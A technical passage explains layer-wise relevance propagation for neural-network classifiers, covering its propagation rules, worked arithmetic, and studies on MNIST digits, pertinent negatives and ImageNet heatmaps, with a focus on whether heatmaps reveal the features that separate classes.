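# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the features that decide between classes

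## How layer-wise relevance propagation works, and what a class boundary is

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual outputs of a neural network. It takes the score that a trained network has computed for one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to divide it among the inputs. In image classification the inputs are pixels, and the result usually appears as a heatmap, in which colour represents each pixel's share of the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) so that a human expert could check a classifier's reasoning as well as its answer. They tried it on geometric shapes, handwritten digits and ordinary photographs.

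LRP is one of many attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same ordering of the features, 0 means no relation). The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each one depends on a choice, either of what to compare the prediction with or, as in LRP, of which quantity to pass through the network and how to divide it.

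LRP explains the score of one class, but a classifier chooses between classes. A pixel can add a great deal to the score for "cat" and exactly as much to the score for "dog", so that it has no effect on which of the two the network chooses. When a heatmap misses the feature that decides between classes, the cause may be the formula that divides the score, the choice of score, the use of pixels for the explanation, or the reader's interpretation. Telling these causes apart takes some arithmetic, starting with the classifier.

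### What an image classifier computes

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Layers of neurons turn that list into a shorter one with a single score per class. Neuron j multiplies each incoming value xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products, adds a constant bⱼ (the bias) and applies a simple function g to the sum:

zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

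xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

The product zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, and it can be negative. Training sets the weights and biases. The most common choice of g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with a negative sum therefore outputs zero for that image and contributes nothing to the next layer.

Stacking such layers makes the computation very hard to follow by eye. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, uses the example of VGG-16, a popular image classifier with 16 layers and 138 million weights. It performs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels.

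The last layer has one neuron per class. Its outputs are the logits, the raw class scores, and here s(A) stands for the logit of class A. A function named softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities:

p(A) = exp(s(A)) / Σ exp(s(c)), with the sum running over every class c

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The ratio of two class probabilities is p(A)/p(B) = exp(s(A) − s(B)), where s is the logit, so the odds between two classes depend only on the difference of their logits. A logit of 6 for class A doesn't determine the prediction by itself, because the network predicts A if every other logit is below 6 but not if class B has a logit of 7.

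### What the numbers in a heatmap mean

LRP gives every pixel d a relevance R(d) so that the relevances add up, at least approximately, to the score being explained. A positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. For display, Bach and colleagues divide all relevances by the largest absolute value in the image and map the range from −1 to +1 onto a colour scale. This scaling discards the size of the score, so predictions with high and low scores can produce equally vivid pictures.

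A linear score f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b is easy to decompose, because the relevance of input i is the term wᵢxᵢ. Samek and colleagues contrast this with sensitivity analysis, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes. For a linear score, the sensitivity to input i is wᵢ, which is the same for every image, whether or not the feature is present. The relevance also depends on the image, and it is zero when xᵢ is zero, however large the weight.

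Deep networks have no such ready-made decomposition, because each neuron mixes its inputs and ReLU switches some neurons off. LRP applies the idea from the linear case to one neuron at a time, working backwards from the output to the pixels.

### The propagation, step by step

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, which computes the value of every neuron for the image. The user then picks a class, normally the one the network predicted, and sets the relevance of its output neuron to its logit and that of all other output neurons to zero. If the prediction is wrong, or the user wants to know what in the image supports another class, the propagation can start from that other class's logit instead.

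Next, each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it. The simplest propagation rule, known as the z rule or LRP-0, does this in proportion to the contributions of the forward pass. Neuron j sends input i the amount

(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

and an input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from all of them. The same step repeats at the next layer down until the relevance reaches the pixels.

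Without biases, the fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ add up to 1 at every neuron, so each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, and the pixel relevances sum to the logit. A bias breaks conservation because the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the neuron's relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs. Treating biases as extra inputs with their own relevance restores the total, but the pixel relevances alone no longer account for all of it.

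A small network shows the procedure at work. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one logit and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂)

s = 3h₁ − 0.5h₂

At x = (1, 1) the forward pass gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 4 and s = 6 − 2 = 4, so the output neuron has a relevance of 4. h₁ contributed 6 to s and h₂ contributed −2, so h₁ receives (6/4) · 4 = 6 and h₂ receives (−2/4) · 4 = −2. One layer down, x₁ contributed 3 to h₁ and x₂ contributed −1, so h₁ passes (3/2) · 6 = 9 to x₁ and (−1/2) · 6 = −3 to x₂. x₁ contributed 1 to h₂ and x₂ contributed 3, so h₂ passes −0.5 to x₁ and −1.5 to x₂. In total x₁ gets 8.5 and x₂ gets −4.5, which add up to the output's relevance of 4.

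Even in this two-input example, an input's relevance can differ from the effect of removing that input. Setting x₁ to zero makes the sum inside h₁ negative, so the neuron switches off and the logit drops from 4 to −1.5. That is a drop of 5.5, although the relevance of x₁ was 8.5. The two do match for x₂, which has a relevance of −4.5, because setting it to zero raises the logit from 4 to 8.5. Sarpong and Commey name the confusion of attribution with the effect of an intervention as a major source of misinterpretation.

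### Rules that treat negative evidence differently

The z rule works poorly when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. zⱼ is then close to zero, so the fractions become very large and the inputs receive large relevances of opposite sign. The other common rules address this problem and differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions.

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator, so the fraction becomes zᵢⱼ/(zⱼ ± ε). The relevances keep the signs they had under the z rule, but some relevance disappears at every neuron, and most of it disappears where the contributions are weak or contradictory. If ε is very large, no relevance is passed on.

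In the alpha-beta rule, positive and negative contributions go into separate accounts. Write zⱼ⁺ for the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j and zⱼ⁻ for the sum of the negative ones. Input i then receives

(α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

This notation is from Samek and colleagues. Bach and colleagues (2015) wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so a β of 1 in the later notation is a β of −1 in the earlier one. Copying settings from one paper to the other without converting β therefore changes the rule. Bach and colleagues give the example α = β = 1/2, which in their notation means that an input that pushed a neuron down receives relevance of the same sign as one that pushed it up.

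Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones. If the starting logit is positive, every pixel has a relevance of zero or more, so the heatmap shows no evidence against the class.

The gamma rule replaces each positive weight w with w + γw and leaves negative weights as they are, so negative contributions still count, but less. As γ grows, the rule approaches z-plus.

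Applied to the small network at x = (1, 1), where the logit is 4, the rules give these results:

| Propagation rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 8.5 | −4.5 | 4 |
| epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.48 | −2.56 | 1.92 |
| gamma, γ = 1 | 5.56 | −1.56 | 4 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, standard form | 14 | −14 | 0 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, with correction | 15 | −11 | 4 |
| z-plus | 4 | 0 | 4 |

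The example uses ε = 1 only to make the leak visible. This is far larger than a practical value; Samek and colleagues use 0.001 in one of their experiments. The z-plus rule assigns x₂ no relevance, although removing x₂ would more than double the logit.

The rule behind the two alpha-beta lines conserves relevance only if every neuron has both positive and negative contributions, and h₂ has no negative ones. Implementations then drop the β term but still multiply the positive part by α, so h₂ receives −4 and passes on −8. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the literature leaves this condition implicit, and they give their own example in which inputs that should share 6 units of relevance receive 18. They correct this by sending all of a neuron's relevance through the contributions of one sign when the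 other is absent.

For real networks, Samek and colleagues recommend different rules at different depths. In a deep network, the z rule closely follows the gradient, which varies so much between inputs that the heatmap becomes noisy. They recommend the z rule only for the very top layers, epsilon for the fully connected layers near the output, and gamma or alpha-beta for the convolutional layers below, where the effect of a single pixel is hard to determine. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying z-plus in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to tune, though they note that it tends to be somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers.

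### Constraints that many rules satisfy

The original definition of LRP already allowed for many rules. Bach and colleagues defined it by the constraints that a neuron's relevance must equal both the sum of what it receives from above and the sum of what it sends below. They state that different algorithms with different results can satisfy this definition. They also show that conservation alone guarantees very little. A rule could divide a score among the inputs by the absolute size of their contributions. If neuron h₁ has a value of 2, from contributions of 3 and −1, this rule would assign 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. The total is still 2, but x₂ gets positive relevance even though it lowered the value of h₁.

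Gibaru and Nyiri describe the same freedom more exactly. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections and require that what enters a hidden neuron also leaves it, as with electric current at a junction. Many flows meet this condition. Choosing one requires a reference flow, which assigns each connection a number from the forward pass and so fixes the proportions in which each neuron divides its relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one conserving flow matches these proportions, meaning that its relative entropy to them (a measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another) is zero. If the reference consists of the signed contributions zᵢⱼ, the result is the z rule. Using only their positive parts gives z-plus, and a weighted mixture of the positive and negative parts gives alpha-beta.

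Choosing a propagation rule thus amounts to choosing a reference flow. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem does not identify a preferred reference or guarantee that the resulting heatmap is faithful to the network. Adding up to the right total is therefore not enough reason to trust a heatmap.

Their measurements on VGG-16 show how much the results depend on the rule. On 200 photographs, every rule they tested conserved the logit almost exactly when the biases were counted as inputs. The biases received 92% of the logit on average under the z rule and 16% under z-plus. Under the z rule, half of the pixel relevances were also negative, with signs alternating from pixel to pixel. The researchers then blurred small patches of each photograph, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant, and compared the two results. A larger difference indicates a better ordering.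 The difference was 0.053 for the z rule, −0.001 for a random ordering, and 0.431 for z-plus.

That is good evidence against reading raw z-rule heatmaps of deep networks patch by patch. It is weaker evidence that z-plus finds what decides between classes, because Gibaru and Nyiri note that the blurring test gives high scores to maps that cover the object. A map can cover a dog well without marking the features that distinguish its breed.

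### Contribution, boundary, information and plausibility

A statement such as "the network looked at the beak" can mean several things, and a heatmap supports only one of them directly.

LRP assigns each pixel in an image a *contribution to a score*, which is the amount of one logit attributed to that pixel under a given propagation rule.

The *class boundary* between A and B is the set of inputs at which the classifier scores the two classes equally, s(A) = s(B). If no third class scores higher, a small step off the boundary in one direction makes the classifier output A, and a small step in the other direction makes it output B. A *boundary cue* is an input property that, when changed, switches a classifier's output from one class to another. Each cue is specific to a pair of classes and to a classifier, since another classifier trained on the same images may rely on something else.

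A feature is *informative* if knowing its value changes the probability of the class. Whether a feature is informative depends only on the images and their labels, regardless of what any model does with it.

A *plausible feature* is one that a person would use to name the class.

Herring gulls and yellow-legged gulls illustrate these distinctions. They look much alike, but adult herring gulls have pink legs. Suppose a classifier has learned to distinguish the two species in photographs. The white head, grey back and hooked beak may contribute heavily to both logits, and a layperson would call them plausible because they make the bird look like a gull. Leg colour is informative, but it is a boundary cue only if the classifier uses it to separate the species, and the classifier may have ignored the legs because grass or water often hides them. If most of the yellow-legged gulls in the collection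 were photographed in Mediterranean harbours, the harbour wall would also be informative. It could well be the boundary cue, even though a birdwatcher would not give it as a reason for the identification.

A heatmap that highlights the head and beak would look sensible in all of these cases. It would correctly show what contributed to the logit, but not whether the legs, the wall or something else decided between the classes.

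### Two logits with a shared part

The gap between contribution and boundary appears in the simplest classifier one can write down. Let it have two inputs and two classes, with logits

A = 5x₁ + x₂

B = 5x₁ − x₂

At x = (1, 1), the score is 6 for A and 4 for B, so the classifier predicts A with a softmax probability of about 88%. LRP for A gives x₁ a relevance of 5 and x₂ a relevance of 1. A heatmap would show x₁ with 83% of the relevance, and a reader would naturally conclude that the classifier chose A mainly because of x₁.

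The difference between the logits is A − B = 2x₂. Since x₁ cancels, the class boundary is the line x₂ = 0. Setting x₁ to 0 or 1,000 leaves the classifier's answer at A, with the same 88% probability. Changing x₂ from 1 to −1 makes the logits 4 and 6, and the answer becomes B. So x₂ is the boundary cue, and it receives 17% of the relevance.

The problem comes from the choice of score, not the propagation rule, because a single logit includes evidence that both classes share. The logit is linear and has no bias, and neither contribution to A is negative at this input. With no negative evidence to treat differently, every rule described above gives x₁ five times the relevance of x₂. The heatmap is correct for A's score, since five sixths of the 6 comes from x₁, but a reader would be wrong to take the largest part of that score as the reason A beat B.

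Bach and colleagues originally described LRP for a classifier with a single output and a threshold at zero. A positive output means the structure is present, a negative output means it is absent, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. The score being explained is therefore zero at the class boundary. This link is explicit in the paper's alternative method, a Taylor expansion around a point where the output is zero. When the explained score is one of several logits, it need not be zero at the boundary. In the example, A is zero at x = (1, −5), but B is 10 there, so the classifier clearly favours B. At x = (1, 0), where the classifier is undecided, both logits are 5.

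The example generalizes to any classifier and any function g of the input. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the differences between logits unchanged, so the predicted classes and the class boundaries stay the same. The softmax probabilities also stay the same, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Someone who sees only the predictions and probabilities therefore cannot tell the two classifiers apart.

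Their heatmaps differ because LRP now starts from s(A) + g(x), and conservation requires the relevances to add up to that new total. Unless the biases absorb the whole change, some of it must go to the pixels. In the two-input classifier, subtracting 5x₁ from both logits leaves A = x₂ and B = −x₂, so x₂ holds all the relevance. Adding 95x₁ to both instead gives A = 100x₁ + x₂, and x₁ holds 99% of the relevance. The input x₁ plays no part in deciding between the two classes, and neither change alters any decision or probability. In a deep network, the same manipulation takes only a small edit to the last layer, adding the same set of numbers to the weights of every class.

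It is fair to object that nobody edits networks like this, and that a heatmap should describe the network as it is. The argument also does not show that trained networks contain a large part common to all their logits. The usual training loss gives little reason to expect one, since at each example it pushes some logits up and others down by amounts that sum to zero. But training can readily produce a part common to a few related classes. For example, fur may raise the logits of a hundred dog breeds and lower those of lorries and teapots. In a decision between two breeds, that part cancels just as 5x₁ does.

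The part of a logit that two classes share is still useful, because it may not cancel against other classes. If we add a third class to the example, with a constant logit C = 3, the logits at x = (1, 1) are 6, 4 and 3, and the prediction is still A. Setting x₁ to zero lowers A to 1 and B to −1, so the prediction changes to C. This makes x₁ a boundary cue between A and C but not between A and B, yet the heatmap for A gives it 83% of the relevance in both comparisons.

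## Handwritten digits told apart by an empty space

Drawing a line across the top of an open 4 turns it into a 9, and closing the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8. In both pairs, the first digit lacks a stroke that the second has, so a classifier may tell them apart by the blank space where that stroke would be.

Bach and colleagues tried LRP on such pairs in their 2015 paper, using MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. With only ten classes, people can easily judge the evidence both for and against each one. In the paper's example, a vertical bar is evidence for a 1, and so is the absence of a horizontal bar at the top, because that bar would make it a 7.

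### Heatmaps that mark the gap

The first network had two hidden layers of 400 neurons and classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. Its input pixels were normalised to an average of zero, so ink gave strong input values and blank paper only weak ones. For an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit received strongly positive relevance for both class 2 and class 6. The score for 6 was still negative because the arc at the top of the 2, which a 6 doesn't have, received strongly negative relevance.

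The experiments on blank space used larger networks, with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each. The training digits were shifted by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, which forced the networks to rely on shape instead of position, and 10% salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks) was added. White paper was coded as −1 and black ink as +1 so that the networks could use both as evidence. Some networks used ReLU and others tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Accuracy reached 99.2% after a million training steps and about 97% in networks stopped after 10,000. The heatmaps were computed with the z rule because the epsilon rule leaks relevance, particularly when the explained class is not the digit's own.

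For an image of a 4, the heatmap for class 4 has strong positive relevance in the blank area at the top. The heatmap for class 9 has negative relevance in the same area, where a 9 would have a stroke. For an image of a 3, the middle stroke has positive relevance for both 3 and 8, while the blank area on the left has positive relevance for 3 and negative relevance for 8. These patterns were stable across networks and samples, although relevance was spread over larger areas for the briefly trained ReLU network.

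The middle stroke of the 3 corresponds to x₁ in the two-logit example, and the gap on the left corresponds to x₂. Both are positive in the heatmap for class 3, and only a comparison with the heatmap for class 8 shows which one separates the two digits.

### Pixel flipping

To check whether the marked pixels mattered, Bach and colleagues flipped them and recorded the network's scores. Flipping a pixel meant multiplying its value by −1, which under their coding turns blank into ink and ink into blank. The heatmap of the original digit determined the order of the flips. They averaged the results over the 1,011 threes and 983 fours they counted in the test set.

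One test flipped only blank pixels, starting with those most relevant to the correct class. The score for that class fell quickly, and the network's answer changed from 3 to 8. This is direct evidence that the network uses blank space to tell a 3 from an 8. Flipping the most relevant pixels of either colour also lowered the correct class's score sharply, whereas flipping pixels with relevance near zero lowered it only slowly.

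Bach and colleagues decided against grading heatmaps by how well they cover the digit, because this would count relevance on blank paper as an error even where the blank paper helps tell one digit from another.

Another test first flipped the pixels that were most negative in the heatmap for a wrong class, which removes the evidence against that class. With 8 as the target, the network classified the altered threes as eights at some intermediate stages. With 9 as the target, the fours became a noisy blob on top of a stick. Their score for 4 fell sharply, but their score for 9 rose only moderately.

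One likely reason for this asymmetry is that the heatmap ranks pixels one by one, while a 9 needs a connected line. The procedure does not keep the flipped pixels in a line, and the ranking describes the original image, not the partly altered one. The result for the fours is therefore good evidence that the marked pixels count in favour of 4, but weaker evidence that they separate a 4 from a 9. The altered image looks like a blob on a stick, unlike any training digit, and that unfamiliarity alone might lower the score for 4.

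When the flips removed evidence for the predicted class without targeting another class, sevens ended up in different classes depending on how they were written, and so did eights. Two images of the same digit can therefore have different nearest class boundaries, and the cue that matters at the boundary can differ too.

### The same classifier with blank coded as zero

The heatmaps could mark the gap only because blank paper had a value other than zero. Suppose a pixel in the gap of the 4 has a weight of −0.5 in a linear score for class 4. If blank is −1 and ink is +1, the pixel contributes (−0.5) · (−1) = +0.5 to the score when blank and −0.5 when inked.

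Now recode the images so that blank is 0 and ink is 1. If u is the new pixel value, the old one was x = 2u − 1, and substituting it gives

−0.5x = −0.5(2u − 1) = −u + 0.5

A classifier with weight −1 and bias +0.5 therefore computes exactly the same score from the recoded image. The relevances change:

| | Blank = −1, ink = +1 | Blank = 0, ink = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.5 | −1 |
| Bias | 0 | +0.5 |
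| Score with a blank pixel | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Relevance of the blank pixel | +0.5 | 0 |
| Score with an inked pixel | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Relevance of the inked pixel | −0.5 | −1 |

Filling the gap lowers the score by 1 in either version, so the class boundary hasn't moved. But in the second version the gap looks as neutral as the page margin, and its evidence is assigned to the bias. This happens because the zero point shifted, whereas doubling every pixel value and halving every weight would leave all the relevances unchanged.

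Redistributing the bias equally over the inputs doesn't restore the relevance of the empty space. Suppose three blank pixels have weights of −0.5, −0.3 and +0.2. In the first coding they contribute +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 0.6. After recoding, all three contribute zero and the bias is 0.6. Bach and colleagues mention that the relevance of a bias can be redistributed over the inputs, but equal shares would give each pixel +0.2, including the one that lowered the score.

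All the propagation rules in the previous section have this problem because they multiply a weight by the pixel's value. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that the epsilon rule's result equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which in ReLU networks is the ordinary gradient. A zero-valued pixel therefore always gets zero relevance under this rule.

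Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, applied such a recoding to MNIST. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on digits coded from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and output for every digit, and both reach 98.3% accuracy. Their LRP heatmaps under the z rule still differ, because full ink has the value zero in the second coding, so the strokes rather than the background cannot receive relevance.

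Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint fixed pattern to every digit instead of a constant, and again set the biases to cancel it. They computed the pattern from a drawing of a cat, and the LRP heatmap for a digit showed a cat. Nobody would add such a pattern by accident, but people often shift all pixel values by a constant when preparing images, which also moves the zero point.

The recoding argument is about one function written in two ways. But two networks trained separately on the two codings might learn different functions, and Bach and colleagues chose −1 and +1 partly to influence what their networks learned. Their success with the gap may therefore be partly due to the training as well as the explanation.

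The gap is missing from the heatmap partly because of the rule at the first layer, which a user can replace. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls the zero relevance of zero inputs an obvious sign of bias and points to special rules for the input layer. One such rule could compare each pixel with the permitted value that gives the neuron its lowest sum. For the pixel in the gap, that value is ink. The blank pixel then gets 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 in the first coding and 0 − (−1) = 1 in the second, so the heatmap no longer depends on the coding.

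The problem also arises outside image classification. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018) studies networks that score how a small molecule binds to a protein. Their input is a grid of atom densities, in which empty space represents the surrounding solvent and has the value zero. The paper introduces conserved LRP, a variant that keeps relevance from being lost at inactive neurons, and uses it to show what the empty space contributes to the score.

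### Implicit baselines

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that an explanation of a model needs a baseline, just as judging a car's speed requires something stationary to compare it with, normally the road. They argue that most methods leave this baseline unstated. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual one. They show that multiplying the input by its gradient is the same method with a single step and a baseline of all zeros. On their account, these methods explain the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

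Cui and Fan don't analyse LRP, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues extends the point to it. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule implicitly uses the all-zero image as its baseline. This is only approximate if the hidden layers have biases, because the relevances then may not add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the actual image and the all-zero image.

The appearance of the all-zero image depends on how the pixels are coded. In the digits of Bach and colleagues, it is a uniformly grey page, and blank and ink pixels have values of opposite sign. If blank is 0 and ink is 1, it is an empty page, so a blank pixel doesn't differ from it. In the second network of Kindermans and colleagues, it is a page covered with ink.

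This counts against Cui and Fan's recommendation of an all-zero image, which they equate with a black one, as the baseline closest to how people and models perceive pictures. The digits show that zero has no fixed visual meaning. They also advise that any image can serve as the baseline as long as the reader treats the result as a comparison with that image, and this advice holds up better. For a 4 that might have been a 9, a useful baseline is the same 4 with its top closed. Going from that baseline to the actual image changes the gap pixel from ink to blank, which adds (−0.5) · (−1 − 1) = 1 to the score in the first coding and (−1) · (0 − 1) = 1 in the second.

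### When a class has no mark of its own

An image has pixels where the missing stroke would be, but a sentence has no token (the unit of text a language model reads) for a word it doesn't contain. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested how LRP behaves when the missing feature is a word. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa 200 times on the same 10,000 ten-word sentences, each time with a different random seed. One class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other "James". They kept 100 equivalent models, all with perfect test accuracy, and computed LRP explanations for 80 sentences.

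When each class contained a name, only the name received high relevance. The explanations were almost identical from model to model. Loncour and colleagues measured this similarity by correlating each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others; a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the class. Deleting the name would have revealed the class through sentence length. The models again learned the task perfectly. But for sentences without "John", the explanations became flatter and agreement between models dropped to about 0.7. The highest average relevance now fell on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

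A correlation of 0.7 is far above the value near 0 that random explanations would give, and some of this agreement between models may reflect a real cue. A random word in place of a name can make a sentence incoherent, as Loncour and colleagues acknowledge, and a model could learn to notice that. But the words at the two ends of the sentence don't mark the class, and their relevance is not evidence that the classifier relies on them.

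A very small classifier shows why there may be no relevance to find when a word's absence decides the class. Let j be 1 if a sentence contains "John" and 0 otherwise, and let the logits be 2j for the class with the name and 1 for the class without it. A sentence with "John" gets logits of 2 and 1, and any other sentence gets 0 and 1. Without "John", the winning logit comes entirely from a bias, so no word receives any relevance. Coding absence as −1 instead of 0 would help here because j is an explicit input, but a model that takes only the words present as input has no such number to recode.

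An attribution can reveal this cue on an input that contains the missing concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and another source of positive input. Images of the class in question usually lack the concept, so an ordinary attribution computed on them can't show it. Hesse and colleagues therefore explain the class's score on images of other classes, where the unwanted concept is present and should receive negative relevance.

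The researchers tested the idea on a hand-built network, where they knew the right answer. One of its outputs responds to movement from left to right, and movement from right to left suppresses it. Standard attribution didn't reveal the suppression, but attribution on sequences that contained both movements did.

For the digits, this means explaining the logit for 4 on an image of a 9. If blank is coded as 0 and the weight is −1, the inked pixel at the top receives a relevance of −1, so the cue shows up even in the coding that hid it on the 4. Hesse and colleagues caution that negative relevance can also be noise. The result also answers a more general question than the original heatmap did. It shows what counts against class 4 in another image, but not how much the gap mattered in this particular 4.

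### Pertinent negatives

Doctors sometimes diagnose an illness partly by the symptoms a patient doesn't have. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but without sputum or chills the diagnosis will most likely be flu. Doctors call these absent symptoms pertinent negatives. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to neural networks, defining a pertinent negative as a minimal set of features that must stay absent for the classification to remain the same.

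A pertinent negative is something whose absence from the image supports the class, whereas negative relevance marks something in the image that is evidence against the class.

The method searches for the smallest addition δ to an image x that changes the predicted class t. It minimises

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where f(δ) = max(s(t) − maxᵢ s(i), −κ), with the logits computed for the altered image x + δ and i running over all classes other than t. The value of f falls as the lead of class t shrinks, and it stops falling once another class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition sparse and small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress digits and reconstruct them, so the last term penalises altered images that it reconstructs badly because they don't look like digits. The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each part. The search may add ink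 to the background but not remove any.

Dhurandhar and colleagues applied this to an MNIST classifier with 99.4% accuracy. For a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would make it a 5. For a 4, it was a horizontal line that would make it a 9. The additions changed the class every time, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the method searches for additions that change the class. A pertinent negative is therefore a boundary cue by construction, at least for one image and the class on the other side of the boundary.

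The line that turns the 4 into a 9 contrasts with the noisy blob from pixel flipping. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that the line was much more pronounced with the autoencoder than without it. The autoencoder isn't part of the classifier, so the clearer line reflects what digits normally look like as well as what would change this network's answer.

They also ran LRP on the same digits. Positive relevance mostly followed the strokes, and the background was neutral. On the 4, LRP gave negative relevance to a small curve that extended the upper left stroke towards the right, which at least hints at the 9. But its heatmap didn't mark the gap, unlike those from 2015.

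The disagreement may come from how the pixels were encoded, though the paper doesn't confirm this. Its introduction says background pixels have the value zero, and if so, LRP could not have marked the gap. But the supplement gives the classifier's pixel range as −0.5 to 0.5, and if blank pixels were −0.5, the gap could have received relevance. The paper doesn't state which propagation rule or pixel encoding it used for its LRP heatmaps, so the comparison doesn't show whether LRP fails on this task or only under certain settings.

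Pertinent negatives also have a baseline problem, because adding a feature to an image requires defining which pixel values count as empty. On MNIST, the empty background provides that definition. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most prominent pixel value, such as the median. Hesse and colleagues object that a black pixel in a natural image can itself carry meaning, so it is unclear whether a model relies on the black pixels or on the absence of a concept. For example, the dark pupil of an eye is part of the animal rather than empty space.

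## ImageNet classifiers that give nearly the same heatmap for different classes

Bach and colleagues applied the z rule, which keeps negative relevance, to networks with three hidden layers and obtained different heatmaps for the classes 4 and 9. On photograph classifiers, which have many more layers, the z rule produces noisy heatmaps. The z-plus rule became popular because it gives much cleaner ones. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) examined whether these cleaner heatmaps depend on the class at all.

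The experiments used three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. They applied the z-plus rule to every convolutional and fully connected layer except the first. The first layer used the z-beta rule, which accounts for the permitted range of pixel values. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, passed all the relevance to the neuron that had supplied that value. Average-pooling layers divided the relevance evenly, and biases received none.

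Gu and colleagues used LRP to make four heatmaps for each photograph, one for each of the three highest-scoring classes and one for ten classes together. They drew those ten at random from the hundred highest-scoring classes so that the starting score would be positive. Within each network the four heatmaps were almost identical, though VGG-16's were the sharpest and AlexNet's were blurry. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each covered both animals. LRP also gave nearly the same heatmap for eight different neurons in the first fully connected layer.

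The pixels marked by these heatmaps still contribute to the class score. When Gu and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the most relevant point with average values, the activation for the true class in VGG-16 fell by 0.371 on average, compared with 0.081 for a randomly placed patch. In AlexNet, the figures were 0.162 and 0.077. But the test didn't record whether replacing the same patch would have lowered a rival class's score just as much, so it doesn't show whether the patch separates the two classes.

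Similar heatmaps can be correct when two logits share most of their evidence, as in the two-logit example. Shared evidence would reasonably explain similar heatmaps for two breeds of dog, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a zebra and an elephant standing side by side, or for ten classes picked at random. The propagation rule is therefore a more likely cause than the choice of score.

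### Active neurons and pooling switches

Gu and colleagues attribute the similar heatmaps to two by-products of the forward pass. The ReLU mask records which neurons are active for an image, and the pooling switches record which neuron had the largest value in each pooling region. Neither depends on the class being explained. Relevance can reach only active neurons and those selected by pooling, so the same pixels receive relevance for every class. In their view, a heatmap mainly shows this fixed pattern. They also dispute deep Taylor decomposition, the theory from which the z-plus rule derives.

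The masks and switches determine where relevance can go, but not how much of it arrives. Suppose two hidden neurons each copy one pixel, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the logits are

A = 9h₁ + h₂

B = h₁ + 9h₂

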